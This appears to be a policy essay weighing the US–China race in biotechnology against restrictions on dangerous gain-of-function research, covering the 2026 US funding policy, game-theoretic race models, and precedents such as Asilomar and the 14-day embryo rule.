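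AI is also a reason for more restriction. NSCEB (2026) reported in its June newsletter that 69 leaders in AI and national security, including the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, had urged Congress to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They argued that screening matters more as AI and biotechnology converge and demand for synthetic DNA grows.

### How much of the race concerns sensitive research

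A country could lead on every indicator in the table without editing an embryo or making a virus more dangerous. The synthetic biology papers come closest to sensitive research, but that field also includes work on microbes that make medicines, fuels and plastics. ChinaTalk's *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit* criticizes the commission for using "biotech" too broadly, without separating research from regulation or pharmaceuticals from agriculture. This broad usage also makes it easy to cite evidence about cancer drugs in an argument about pathogens.

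The commission names equally varied military uses. Many are unlikely to alarm anyone, such as synthetic blood that needs no refrigeration, fuel and food made near the front, camouflage that hides soldiers from thermal cameras, and bacteria that glow near buried explosives. The commission also imagines frightening uses, such as soldiers with genetically enhanced intelligence and endurance, microbes that eat away at bridges, diseases aimed at American crops, and new pathogens that nobody could trace. It presents most of these as possibilities and gives little evidence that anyone is close to achieving them.

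China's intentions are still a reasonable concern. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) told the US International Trade Commission in May 2026 that Beijing describes biotechnology as an emerging area of military competition. China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, which makes civilian research available to its armed forces. The June comparison concludes from this that any Chinese advance in biotechnology directly strengthens the Chinese military. That goes too far, because some advances, such as a better treatment for arthritis, would have little military use.

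On pathogens, the commission relies on the US State Department, which has concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. The department is less certain about China, finding that some Chinese research with both civilian and military uses may violate the treaty that bans such weapons. This suspicion is serious, but it does not show how much work is under way or whether China is ahead. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and is not racing to build them. The commission wants it to keep that commitment and to invest in detecting outbreaks early and making vaccines quickly.

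Bill Drexel makes the fullest case for staying ahead of China in genetic enhancement in *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (The New Atlantis, autumn 2025). He argues that AI will make it possible to read and rewrite genes more fluently than scientists ever have. He expects other methods to come before embryo editing. Parents might create large numbers of embryos from ordinary body cells and use better genetic predictions to choose among them, while doctors edit the genes of adults.

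He expects China to go furthest because it has competitive AI researchers, vast genetic databases and fewer scruples. In 2019 a Chinese laboratory reported putting a human gene linked to brain development into macaque monkeys. Six of the eleven animals died, were aborted or were put down. The Chinese genomics company BGI has looked for the genetic basis of intelligence, and Reuters found in 2021 that it had worked with the Chinese army to develop its prenatal test, which millions of women have taken. The Communist Party has long spoken of improving the "quality" of the population, and its newspaper at first called He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited twins a "splendid triumph".

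This evidence shows interest and ability, but not a state programme to enhance people. China imprisoned He Jiankui after the international outcry, and The New Atlantis essay itself describes an American company, Orchid Health, that screens embryos for their risk of psychiatric disorders and obesity. The military advantage would also be slow to arrive, because a child born from an edited embryo in 2027 could not join an army until about 2045. That would give a rival time to respond if it knew what was happening. Enhancing adults would be quicker but would not involve heritable editing.

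Drexel wants the United States to settle its position on the ethics of human enhancement soon, and perhaps to lead an international declaration before China can set the norms. He doesn't conclude that the country should enhance its own people first, so his argument supports faster diplomacy rather than faster research.

Most of the commission's case therefore leaves open whether to restrict sensitive research. A government could spend the $15 billion, bring drug manufacturing home and still refuse to fund dangerous gain-of-function research. Staying ahead of China and restricting dangerous research conflict when a badly written restriction also covers ordinary work, as critics of the 2025 order feared.

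### When being first pays

Even if few of the indicators concern sensitive research, a race could make countries careless with it. Suppose the United States and China are both developing a product worth 6 to whichever finishes first and nothing to the other. Each can work cautiously or hurry. If only one hurries, it wins. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 3. But hurrying raises the risk of an accident that would harm both countries, so each country that hurries lowers the result for both by 2. The table uses these invented numbers to show each country's result, and also shows the results if the product were worth nothing.

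| What the countries do | Product worth 6 to the winner | Product worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 0 |
| Only the US hurries | US 4, China −2 | US −2, China −2 |
| Only China hurries | US −2, China 4 | US −2, China −2 |
| Both hurry | US −1, China −1 | US −4, China −4 |

In the version with a prize, if China is cautious, the United States gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by holding back. If China hurries, the United States gets −1 by hurrying and −2 by holding back. Hurrying is better by 1 whatever China does, and the same is true for China, so both hurry and get −1 each. Both would have preferred the 3 each would get if they both held back, but neither can secure that result alone.

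When the product is worth nothing, a country that hurries loses 2 whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to hurry, even without a treaty. Mirror bacteria may be such a case, since a cell that nobody can control is of little use to its maker.

More generally, call the prize V and the loss from one country's hurrying c. A country gains by hurrying when V ÷ 2 is greater than c. If V is 6 and c is 2, any penalty greater than 1 for hurrying makes caution the better choice for both countries, provided each can tell when the other is hurrying.

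A government may race to develop a technology it doesn't want because it fears what a rival would do with it. Suppose that winning is worth nothing in itself, but the country that comes second loses 6, perhaps because the winner could threaten it. Hurrying is again better by 1 whatever the other country does. The fear has less force if neither country builds the technology, but then each needs some way of knowing that the other has stopped.

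Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which several teams trade safety for speed. Extra teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about one another's progress. However, the three built the model for AI and assumed that the first system would be powerful enough to transform the world. That assumption suits a contest with one decisive winner, but drug development rarely has one, because a company that comes second can often still sell a competing medicine.

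### Whether talk of a race creates one

If fear can start a race, exaggerating the danger can itself do harm. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* describes a security dilemma, in which each side takes steps to protect itself that look aggressive to the other. American restrictions convince Chinese leaders that Washington wants to hold their country back, so they try to depend less on foreigners. Washington then takes this self-reliance as a sign of hostility and adds more restrictions.

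In October 2026, China proposed limits on exporting certain technologies, including those behind cell and gene therapies. The same month, the Trump administration proposed to screen or prohibit some American deals with Chinese life science companies, partly out of concern that the money might help create biological weapons (Bettelheim, *New alarm over China controlling drug supply chains*, 2026). The timing doesn't prove that either proposal caused the other, and both governments had wanted more control over biotechnology for years.

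The Quincy Institute also objects that the United States learns less about Chinese science when it cuts ties. Papers written jointly by American and Chinese scientists fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022. Chinese science kept growing, which suggests that the separation has done little to slow it. Chinese researchers can still read American journals, but American scientists have fewer partners who might tell them early about new work. More Chinese results also now appear in Chinese-language journals. The institute warns that this makes an unpleasant surprise more likely. It recommends "smart openness", with strict safeguards for the most sensitive work and continued cooperation on the rest.

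So far, much of the damage to research collaboration with China has been outside biology. Collaboration fell most in subjects such as neural networks and wireless communications. Over a decade, it rose by 78 percent in studies of genetic associations and 56 percent in research on liver disease. The July 2026 policy on countries of concern could change that.

Joint papers also give only a partial view. An American who works with a hospital in Shanghai may hear about a new gene therapy, but is unlikely to learn about a secret weapons project. Open cooperation is most useful for learning about research that Chinese scientists are willing to discuss, which may include disputed work on embryos or viruses in university laboratories. The finding from the AI model also suggests that knowing more is not always safer. A country can relax if it learns that its rival has no such project, but it may cut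 corners to catch up if it learns that the rival is slightly ahead.

### Theft and dependence

Those who want to stay ahead reply that openness has already badly hurt the United States. NSCEB describes China's method as stealing a technology, producing it on a huge scale and then cutting off everyone else's supply. The commission says that WuXi AppTec, a Chinese manufacturer that many American drug companies rely on, has passed American intellectual property to the Chinese government. It also objects to lawful purchases, such as BGI's 2012 takeover of the American sequencing company Complete Genomics.

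Executives and investors told NSCEB that running trials in China exposed companies to theft and copying. One said that every innovative American biotechnology company had a "shadow" Chinese firm trying to reproduce its work more cheaply. The commission acknowledged that its staff could not verify these claims. Western companies now share much of the knowledge with Chinese partners by agreement. Bettelheim reported that the commission's November 2026 analysis of 57 licensing deals found Western companies were signing them earlier in a drug's development, which gave their Chinese partners money and experience in bringing treatments to market.

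The argument about dependence is stronger because it does not assume that anyone broke the law. In late 2024, China cut off American access to gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Its proposed export limits of October 2026 suggest that it might similarly restrict advanced treatments. Marta Wosińska of the Brookings Institution notes that a chip shortage may delay a new car or phone, but a drug shortage delays treatment for seizures, infections and severe pain.

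In November 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further and recommended, in a new report, ways to stop clinical trials from moving to China "to evade American rules and ethical standards" (*Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations*, 2026). Multinational companies run only a small share of Chinese trials, which suggests that such moves are not the main reason for China's growth, though some American firms could still be making them. The report's supporters include Jason Kelly, the head of Ginkgo Bioworks, who says the United States is rapidly "offshoring" biotechnology to China. Kelly knows the industry well, but his American company stands to gain from policies that favour American suppliers.

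Cutting China off would also hurt American companies. *At BIO, tension over China biotech deal regulation looms* (Wu, 2026) reported that investors and executives feared blanket bans on Chinese deals would hold back American entrepreneurs. *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (ChinaFile, 2022) argued that biotechnology depends more on international collaboration than other high-tech industries do, especially collaboration between the United States and China. The administration's October proposal is narrower than a blanket ban. It would prohibit American companies from buying shares in certain Chinese firms but still let them pay cash to license a Chinese drug.

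## The case for restricting research at home and pressing others to follow

The United States is now competing with China while restricting research at home. In July 2026 the White House released a policy that bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in any country, and it asked other countries to stop such research. The policy may reduce this research in foreign laboratories even though it does not bind them.

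### Why a ban at home could reduce work abroad

Imperiale estimates that a dozen laboratories do the most contested pathogen work. If that is right, stopping the handful of American ones would end a large share of it. Replacing that work would require a high-containment laboratory, trained staff and experience with the pathogen. But the estimate comes from one expert and doesn't count laboratories that could start such work.

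Some foreign work also depends on American money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) calls itself the world's largest public funder of biomedical research (NIH (2026)), so its decisions can end projects abroad. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, said in July that the decision to fund dangerous research in Wuhan might be among the worst in the history of public health (Paul (2026), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul*). People still dispute what American money paid for there, but if Paul is right, the United States was already funding the kind of work abroad that opponents of bans fear a ban would send there.

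Suppose that a restriction stops five American projects, each carrying one unit of risk, and that one of them reappears in a foreign laboratory that is five times as risky. Total risk stays the same. If the restriction also ends American funding for two projects in equally risky foreign laboratories, and both shut down, it removes another 10 units. The carelessness of foreign laboratories is then a reason to restrict the research, because fewer projects take place in them. The gain would disappear if another funder rescued those two projects. A government that badly wanted the results could probably afford to fund them, so the argument is strongest for university research that no government considers essential.

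Foreign scientists would also have fewer new American methods to copy.

The remaining argument is diplomatic. If an American official asked China to end an experiment while NIH was funding a similar one in Maryland, Chinese officials would reply that the United States was doing the same work. Stopping first removes that objection and gives them less reason to think they must keep up. The United States Government policy accordingly states that the research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance".

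### From the 2025 order to the 2026 policy

The policy carries out Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), warned that dangerous gain-of-function research could cause "widespread mortality" and blamed the Biden administration for weak oversight. It suspended federal funding for the research while officials wrote permanent rules, and ended funding for it in countries of concern. China is the only such country the order names, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also names Iran.

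In June 2025 NIH announced that it would end support for such projects by foreign institutions in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. This included collaborations in which no American money was transferred, so an American laboratory could not leave the forbidden part to a partner in China. NIH suspended the other projects.

The permanent rules came late. In September 2025, the magazine *Reason* reported that biosafety advocates feared the administration was retreating from its promise (Britschgi 2025). The White House approved the rules on 20 July 2026 and released them eight days later. Unlike the funding pause of 2014, they are meant to last, although the White House science office must review them at least every four years.

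### What the policy prohibits

An experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets both parts of a test. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening natural immunity to it, or the protection a vaccine gives
3. helping it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or better at spreading
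5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and a loss of trade in an important farm product. Earlier American rules relied on lists of pathogens, but this policy applies to any microbe or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. Officials have struggled with the definition. Gounder (2026), in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, counted six rewrites in thirteen years.

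A footnote places the creation of mirror organisms under the first outcome. It does not mention research on individual mirror molecules, so it is unclear how close federally funded scientists may come to making a mirror cell. When the policy appeared, no government had passed a law against research on mirror life, and some scientists thought a ban was premature, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the report in *Science*.

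Research that might lead to one of the seven outcomes, but is not expected to, can still receive federal money after an independent body reviews it. Before the review, the scientist and the university must assess the risks and benefits and plan how to change the experiment so that it never becomes dangerous gain-of-function research. The body will include officials and specialists in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, law enforcement and ethics. It should normally report within 90 days, or within 30 when an emergency or national security requires it.

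Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, has argued that funding agencies will no longer be able to review their own work. That is partly true, but the agencies set up the review body, and it only makes recommendations to them.

Scientists who apply for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether their project falls into a restricted category, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Breaking the rules can cost a scientist or a whole institution current funding and up to five years of federal life sciences money, so a university with hundreds of grants would risk far more than any single pathogen project is worth.

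### How far the policy stops research from moving

The policy closes some of the routes by which restricted research could continue and leaves others open:

| How the work might continue | What the policy says |
|---|---|
| Federal money, in a country of concern | Prohibited, for all life sciences research |
| Federal money, in another foreign country | Prohibited if it is dangerous gain-of-function research; other risky work must meet American oversight standards |
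| Private money, at an institution that receives federal life sciences funds | Allowed, but the institution must report it every year |
| Private money, at a company with no federal funds | Allowed; similar precautions "strongly encouraged" |
| Design work done purely on a computer | Allowed unless an entity of concern takes part |
| Foreign money, abroad | Outside American control; the policy "encourages global cessation" |

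The rule on countries of concern covers much more than dangerous experiments. For example, NIH could not fund a heart disease study in Shanghai, however safe the hospital. The policy also bars funding for research outside the United States by particular institutions or people of concern, wherever they are. The rule for the remaining countries is more flexible, because a laboratory with poor oversight can become eligible by improving its oversight.

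Privately funded research is the largest gap in restrictions at home, and only new legislation could close it fully. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties. The Federal Select Agent Program, a partial exception, controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including in private laboratories. Where neither that programme nor a state law such as Florida's applies, a private donor could legally pay for an experiment that NIH may not fund.

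Annual reporting at least lets the government see privately funded work at universities, and the risk of losing federal grants discourages them from hiding it. A company that never takes federal money has no duty to file these reports. According to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*, the 2025 order called for a strategy to "govern, limit and track" research without federal funding. The 2026 policy leaves the question to a working group.

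Congress has considered several bills. GAO describes one from February 2025 that would deny federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research. The bill would indirectly restrict privately funded work, because a university that accepted a private grant for this research would have to give up its federal grants. Two bills from March 2025 would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk research, but would not cover privately funded research. None had closed the gap in oversight of private funding by July 2026, when the administration said it still needed legislation.

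The exemption for computational work matters because a design can easily be sent abroad. Scientists may use federal money to design a new biological agent with software, but they must satisfy the policy before making it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will set up a group to monitor artificial intelligence in biology instead of banning its use in hazardous projects. If better software allows less experienced laboratories to do the work, the argument that only a few can do it will weaken.

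### What has happened since July

Three of the policy's deadlines have passed. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of biology societies, counts them from the policy's release on 28 July. By that count, the review body was due by 26 October, and the list of entities of concern and the funding agencies' guidance were due by 25 November. The guidance may not be due until January 2027, however, because the policy gives agencies 120 days in one passage and 180 in another.

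None of the three appears to have been public by early December 2026. The list may exist anyway, since the policy requires officials to publish it only "as appropriate". An unpublished list would leave American scientists unsure which foreign partners they may work with, and a foreign institute might not know it was listed.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that the 40 projects the agency paused in 2025 must stay paused until the guidance and the review body are in place. In practice, American scientists still face a suspension, without the reviews that would allow safer projects to resume.

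In August, NIH also proposed a biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards, replacing guidelines written for recombinant and synthetic genetic material, and it took comments until 19 October. That month it also revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred its members from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Collecting a virus does not make it more dangerous, so this restriction goes beyond gain-of-function research.

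### The critics and the replies

Most critics of the policy accept that someone should oversee this research. ASM supports "a robust oversight process" but objects to the high penalties (ASM (2026)). It also finds the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous gain-of-function research ambiguous. This distinction matters a great deal to scientists, because the government will never fund dangerous work but may fund potentially dangerous work.

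The immunologist Gigi Gronvall points out that scientists do experiments because they often can't predict the results. Yet they must declare in advance whether an experiment might become dangerous, and they risk their funding if they fail to recognise and report a dangerous result. Clearer rules could not entirely remove this difficulty. Gronvall also accuses the administration of treating scientists, rather than disease, as the enemy, and of betting that no serious epidemic will occur during its term.

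Lipsitch has long advocated tighter controls, so he is harder to dismiss as a defender of his own field's funding. He cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. Reardon reported his complaint that officials could apply the 2026 policy too loosely or too strictly, and the policy's text supports both concerns. A cautious official could read "significant negative societal consequences" to cover much ordinary research. A lenient one could rely on another footnote, under which officials should weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against its dangers.

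The stricter reading seems to have prevailed so far, judging by the paused projects. About half involve tuberculosis, which scientists do not generally expect to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Others study human antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly. A treatment-resistant strain of tuberculosis would still be a serious threat, and the suspension was supposed to be temporary. But stopping low-risk work removes little danger and may deprive patients of a better treatment.

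The administration replies that it has protected useful research. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and defences against biological weapons. Work counts as potentially dangerous only if experts expect a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This partly answers Gronvall, since a scientist need not foresee every conceivable result. But the policy gives no figure for "non-trivial", and reviewers at different universities may interpret it differently.

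In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) defended the policy as a response to research that could endanger American lives. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University microbiologist who wants to restrict funding, made the same point about the 2025 order, telling NPR that an accidental or deliberate release could cause a pandemic (WBHM's *Trump restricts funding for ‘gain-of-function’ research*). Neither addresses the complaint about tuberculosis, since someone can agree with Ebright about pandemic viruses and still think the government has paused the wrong projects.

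These objections from ASM, Gronvall and Lipsitch are about lost benefits, while Giordano and DiEuliis warn that the work could move to rival nations. The 2026 policy addresses that warning only where American money funds the foreign work. Vague rules could drive more research abroad if they lead careful scientists to take posts there, but they could equally lead those scientists to study something else.

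Allen Segal of ASM welcomed the pressure on other countries, but he thinks the United States should spend money on safer laboratories and better training instead of prohibiting research at home. His approach would keep American expertise and some influence over foreign partners. But the United States would then be asking other countries to be cautious while it continued some of the most dangerous experiments.

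### Whether other countries will follow

The US health department invited other countries to join in ending the research but named no government that had agreed (HHS). The policy proposes no treaty, inspections or reward for countries that stop. The Chinese translation of the *Science* report gave readers in China a detailed account of American scientists' objections but included no response from Chinese officials, so it reveals little about what Beijing thinks.

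American funding gives Washington the most influence over laboratories that want it and can qualify for it. An institute in a country not designated a country of concern might improve its safety standards to win an NIH grant. A Chinese institute has no such incentive, because it is ineligible whatever its safety standards. The policy therefore puts less pressure on China, the country that most worries American officials, than on countries whose institutes can still qualify.

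Offering to remove China from the list in exchange for inspections would give it an incentive to accept them, but the deal would be difficult to reach. American officials also distrust China over technology theft and its military's access to civilian research, and safer laboratories would not resolve either concern. Members of Congress who blame NIH for funding work in Wuhan would be unlikely to accept new grants there.

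China may also doubt that the United States has really stopped. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, but it can leave out anything that might compromise national security, and officials can ask it to speed up reviews of research they consider critical to national security. That research would still have to fall outside the prohibited category, but a foreign government would have to trust the Americans' own judgement that it did. Privately funded experiments could also continue. A law covering privately funded research would make the American request more credible, and so would letting foreign experts see how the review body reaches its decisions.

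## The case for rules set by leading democracies

Supporters of rules set by leading democracies would keep sensitive research legal in countries with strong science, independent courts and a free press. These countries would put the work under strict public rules and use their influence to get others to adopt the same rules. A government that bans an experiment can ask other countries to stop too, but it can no longer show them a safe way to do the work.

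Most people who make this argument focus on embryos. In 2015 the law professor Henry Greely, writing for Stanford Law School, praised Britain's handling of mitochondrial transfer, a fertility technique that can prevent some inherited diseases. Experts debated the science and ethics, Parliament voted to allow the technique, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the British regulator, then licensed particular clinics. Greely wanted elected governments to decide on heritable editing too, and accepted that Germany might ban it while Singapore encouraged it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge welcomed longer experiments on embryos and said Britain was fortunate to have the HFEA to oversee them.

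*Should We Alter the Human Genome?*, an opinion article published in Scientific American around 2020, argued that because American science did so much to develop genome editing, the country's democratic institutions should take "a corresponding lead in confronting questions of governance". But it also called for a moratorium while the public debated, so it only partly supports this position. On pathogens, the nearest equivalent is Allen Segal's proposal for safer laboratories and better training.

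### How a rule spreads

Journals can refuse to publish work that breaks a rule. Huang Junjiu, who led the first CRISPR experiment on human embryos in 2015, said that *Nature* and *Science* had rejected his paper, partly on ethical grounds. A journal based in Beijing published it instead, so he lost the prestige of appearing in either journal, but anyone could still read the results.

Funders can attach conditions to their money. The safety guidelines for genetic engineering that NIH issued in June 1976 applied immediately to its own laboratories and to everyone with an NIH grant or contract. NIH (1976) also expected other laboratories to adopt them, in the United States and abroad.

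Companies want to sell in rich countries, so they have to meet those countries' rules. The American budget rider on edited embryos works this way. As The New Atlantis' *Take No for an Answer on Genetic Engineering* explains, nobody can legally sell the treatment in the United States without the Food and Drug Administration's approval, which the rider blocks. A foreign company faces the same barrier as a Californian one, though it could still treat Americans who travelled to its clinic abroad.

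Scientists also want the respect of their peers. In 2016 an American team grew human embryos for almost two weeks and stopped by day 14, the internationally accepted limit, though no American law required it. British law required a team that reported similar work to stop by then. A rule spreads most lastingly when other countries write it into their own laws, as Canada, South Korea, Sweden and others have done with this limit (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021, *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*).

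A scientist who disagrees with a rule can ignore his colleagues' disapproval more easily than he can replace a lost grant. A rule's success therefore depends heavily on whether a country already wants to follow it, and the two best-known cases differ from the dispute with China in this respect.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better. They also asked NIH to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

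The meeting agreed that the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The NIH guidelines that followed were stricter than the meeting's recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They bound only people who took NIH money, but *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reported that other federal agencies had adopted them and that most companies had chosen to comply. Companies may have complied partly to avoid stricter rules. The guidelines helped to forestall the stringent regulation that Congress had been moving towards, according to *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, a chapter from a 1984 congressional report.

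Europe's response is the best evidence that a rule can spread. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization, a private association of leading scientists, discussed a draft of the NIH guidelines in February 1976, along with a proposal to adopt them across Western Europe. By May 1977 the committee was also considering separate Canadian, French and German guidelines.

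But Europeans did more than copy the Americans. Britain appointed its own expert committee in July 1974, seven months before Asilomar. Almost a third of the people at the meeting came from outside the United States, and the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner helped to organise it. EMBO's advisers later influenced both the American guidelines and their subsequent relaxation.

The Europeans' motives were partly competitive. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled a colleague's suspicion that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they would keep exploring their first exciting results while urging everyone else to wait. EMBO wanted the same rules on both sides of the Atlantic so that European scientists would not be at a disadvantage. People who worry about China today make a similar complaint about restrictions that bind only one side.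 In the 1970s, common rules partly answered that complaint.

However, American rules could spread easily in Western Europe because its governments were American allies and its scientists wanted to do the research, which the guidelines allowed. Regulators also soon relaxed the guidelines, so a high-containment laboratory that European governments had paid for in Heidelberg was obsolete almost as soon as it was ready. Asilomar therefore provides little evidence about whether a rival would accept a rule that permanently denied it something it wanted.

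The process wasn't very democratic either, since the scientists had largely drafted the rules for their own work. According to the Scientific American article, the lack of public involvement in early biotechnology led to decades of distrust of genetically modified crops.

### The 14-day limit

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory came out of a more public process. People usually trace it to the Warnock report, which a British government committee published in 1984, although an American advisory board had proposed it five years earlier after eleven public hearings. Britain debated the report for six years and then made it a crime to exceed the limit.

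The committees chose 14 days for biological reasons. At about that time, a line called the primitive streak appears, which is the first visible sign that the embryo is organising itself into a body. An embryo also seems unable to split into twins after this point, so some people regard it as the moment when an individual begins to exist. The streak is easy to see, which makes the rule easy to check.

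Many countries adopted the limit, but not all did so in the same form:

| Country | Rule on growing human embryos in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Britain, Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden | 14 days, by law |
| China, Japan, Malaysia | 14 days, mainly through government guidelines |
| United States | No legal limit, but no federal money for the research |
| Israel | Regulated, without a specific limit |
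| Austria, Germany, Italy, Russia, Turkey | Research on human embryos banned |

China adopted the 14-day rule in 2003, in guidelines on embryonic stem cells. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, say in *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule* that embryo research had caused little controversy in China, and that the government introduced the rule mainly to respond to international concerns. This is the clearest evidence that China can adopt a norm set by democracies without a treaty or a threat.

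But a country can adopt a rule without being ready to enforce it. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* (Xue and Shang, 2022) reports criticism that the 2003 guidelines repeated Western principles without explaining how to apply them.

China also gave up nothing at the time, because the limit had never stopped an experiment. Before 2016, nobody had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, told the Science Media Centre that the limit may have been no more than "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

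Since 2016, the limit has begun to constrain research. *Key Messages*, a June 2026 briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, says that scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because their technique can go no further. Matthews and colleagues found that, as of 2021, scientists everywhere still appeared to respect the limit, even in countries that did not require it. This is evidence of restraint, but it covers only five years and a field in which few teams could have gone further.

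### What has happened to the limit since 2021

Pressure to relax the rule began almost as soon as scientists could break it. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body, removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work. Its guidelines now allow a project to go beyond 14 days if local law permits it, the public supports it, and specialists have reviewed the science and the ethics, according to *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public*. The guidelines can't override national law.

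Asian governments have not followed so far. In *What counts as an embryo?*, Sawai, Ishida and colleagues found in August 2026 that China, Japan, Malaysia and Singapore all still had the 14-day limit. Malaysia mentioned the ISSCR's change when it revised its guidelines in 2024 but kept the limit.

The Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended a 28-day limit, as Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports. The HFEA proposed the same limit in 2024, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended 30 days, so that scientists could study how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes and how the first organs form. Anyone who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a time limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it as a condition of the licence.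 The proposal has not changed the law, and the legal limit was still 14 days the next day, when Marsden (2026) described the debate in *The ethics of extending limit on embryo research*.

A sceptic could say that the limit lasted only as long as nobody needed to break it. Some of its defenders say that dropping it now would suggest scientists can't be trusted to keep a compromise. Smajdor adds that the public hears about the benefits of longer experiments from the scientists who stand to gain. Supporters can answer that British scientists are still obeying the law while they argue for a change, which Parliament would have to approve. The Nuffield Council would also keep a firm legal limit.

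If Britain extends the limit, its influence could help persuade other countries to loosen the rule. Peng and colleagues point out that researchers in the first country to do so may have a better chance of winning valuable patents. They want the leading countries to agree on a change and make it at about the same time, so that none relaxes its rules just to keep up with the others.

### Disagreements and reversals

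Germany, Britain and the United States have different rules on embryo research, so democracies do not have a single position for other countries to adopt. Matthews and colleagues expect countries to keep choosing different rules, which could make it harder for scientists to collaborate and publish across borders.

Greely answers that different societies may reasonably reach different conclusions. That works for research on embryos but not for research on viruses, which cross borders. Democracies would need to agree on at least a minimum standard for pathogen research, but people disagree widely even within one country, as the dispute between Segal and the American government shows.

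American policy also changes with the president. Many American rules are conditions on federal money, so an administration can often change them without a new law. A foreign government that had copied the US rules on gain-of-function research since 2014 would have had to change course three times by 2025, and few governments would want to rewrite their rules that often.

Yet some American funding rules have lasted. NIH has revised its 1976 guidelines many times but did not propose replacing them with a broader policy until August 2026. Congress has kept renewing the budget rider on edited embryos since 2015, and a committee restored it in 2019 by a nearly unanimous vote. Both rules had broad support, which may matter more to their survival than their legal form. Rules on dangerous pathogens do not yet have such support.

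### China as a source of rules

China depended on Western science much more in 2003 than it does now. It has since overtaken the United States in the most-cited synthetic biology papers. A Chinese team can publish in a Chinese journal, as Huang did, and a Chinese company can sell to patients at home. American officials can no longer use grants to influence Chinese laboratories, because the 2026 policy rules out such grants.

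China still wants international respect. Peng and colleagues advise it to reform its embryo rules gradually and openly, partly to win other countries' trust. But China also increasingly expects to influence other countries. Xue and Shang, who work in Tianjin and London, recommend China's combination of laws and ethical guidelines as a useful example for them.

Chinese rules are not necessarily lax. In April 2025 China's science ministry issued guidelines on embryo models, structures grown from stem cells that resemble early embryos. The guidelines require researchers to decide when to stop growing a model, and forbid anyone to put one into a womb. According to Sawai and colleagues, scholars find most of the principles close to international opinion, even though the government bases them on socialist and communitarian values. Japan extended its own guidelines to embryo models a year later.

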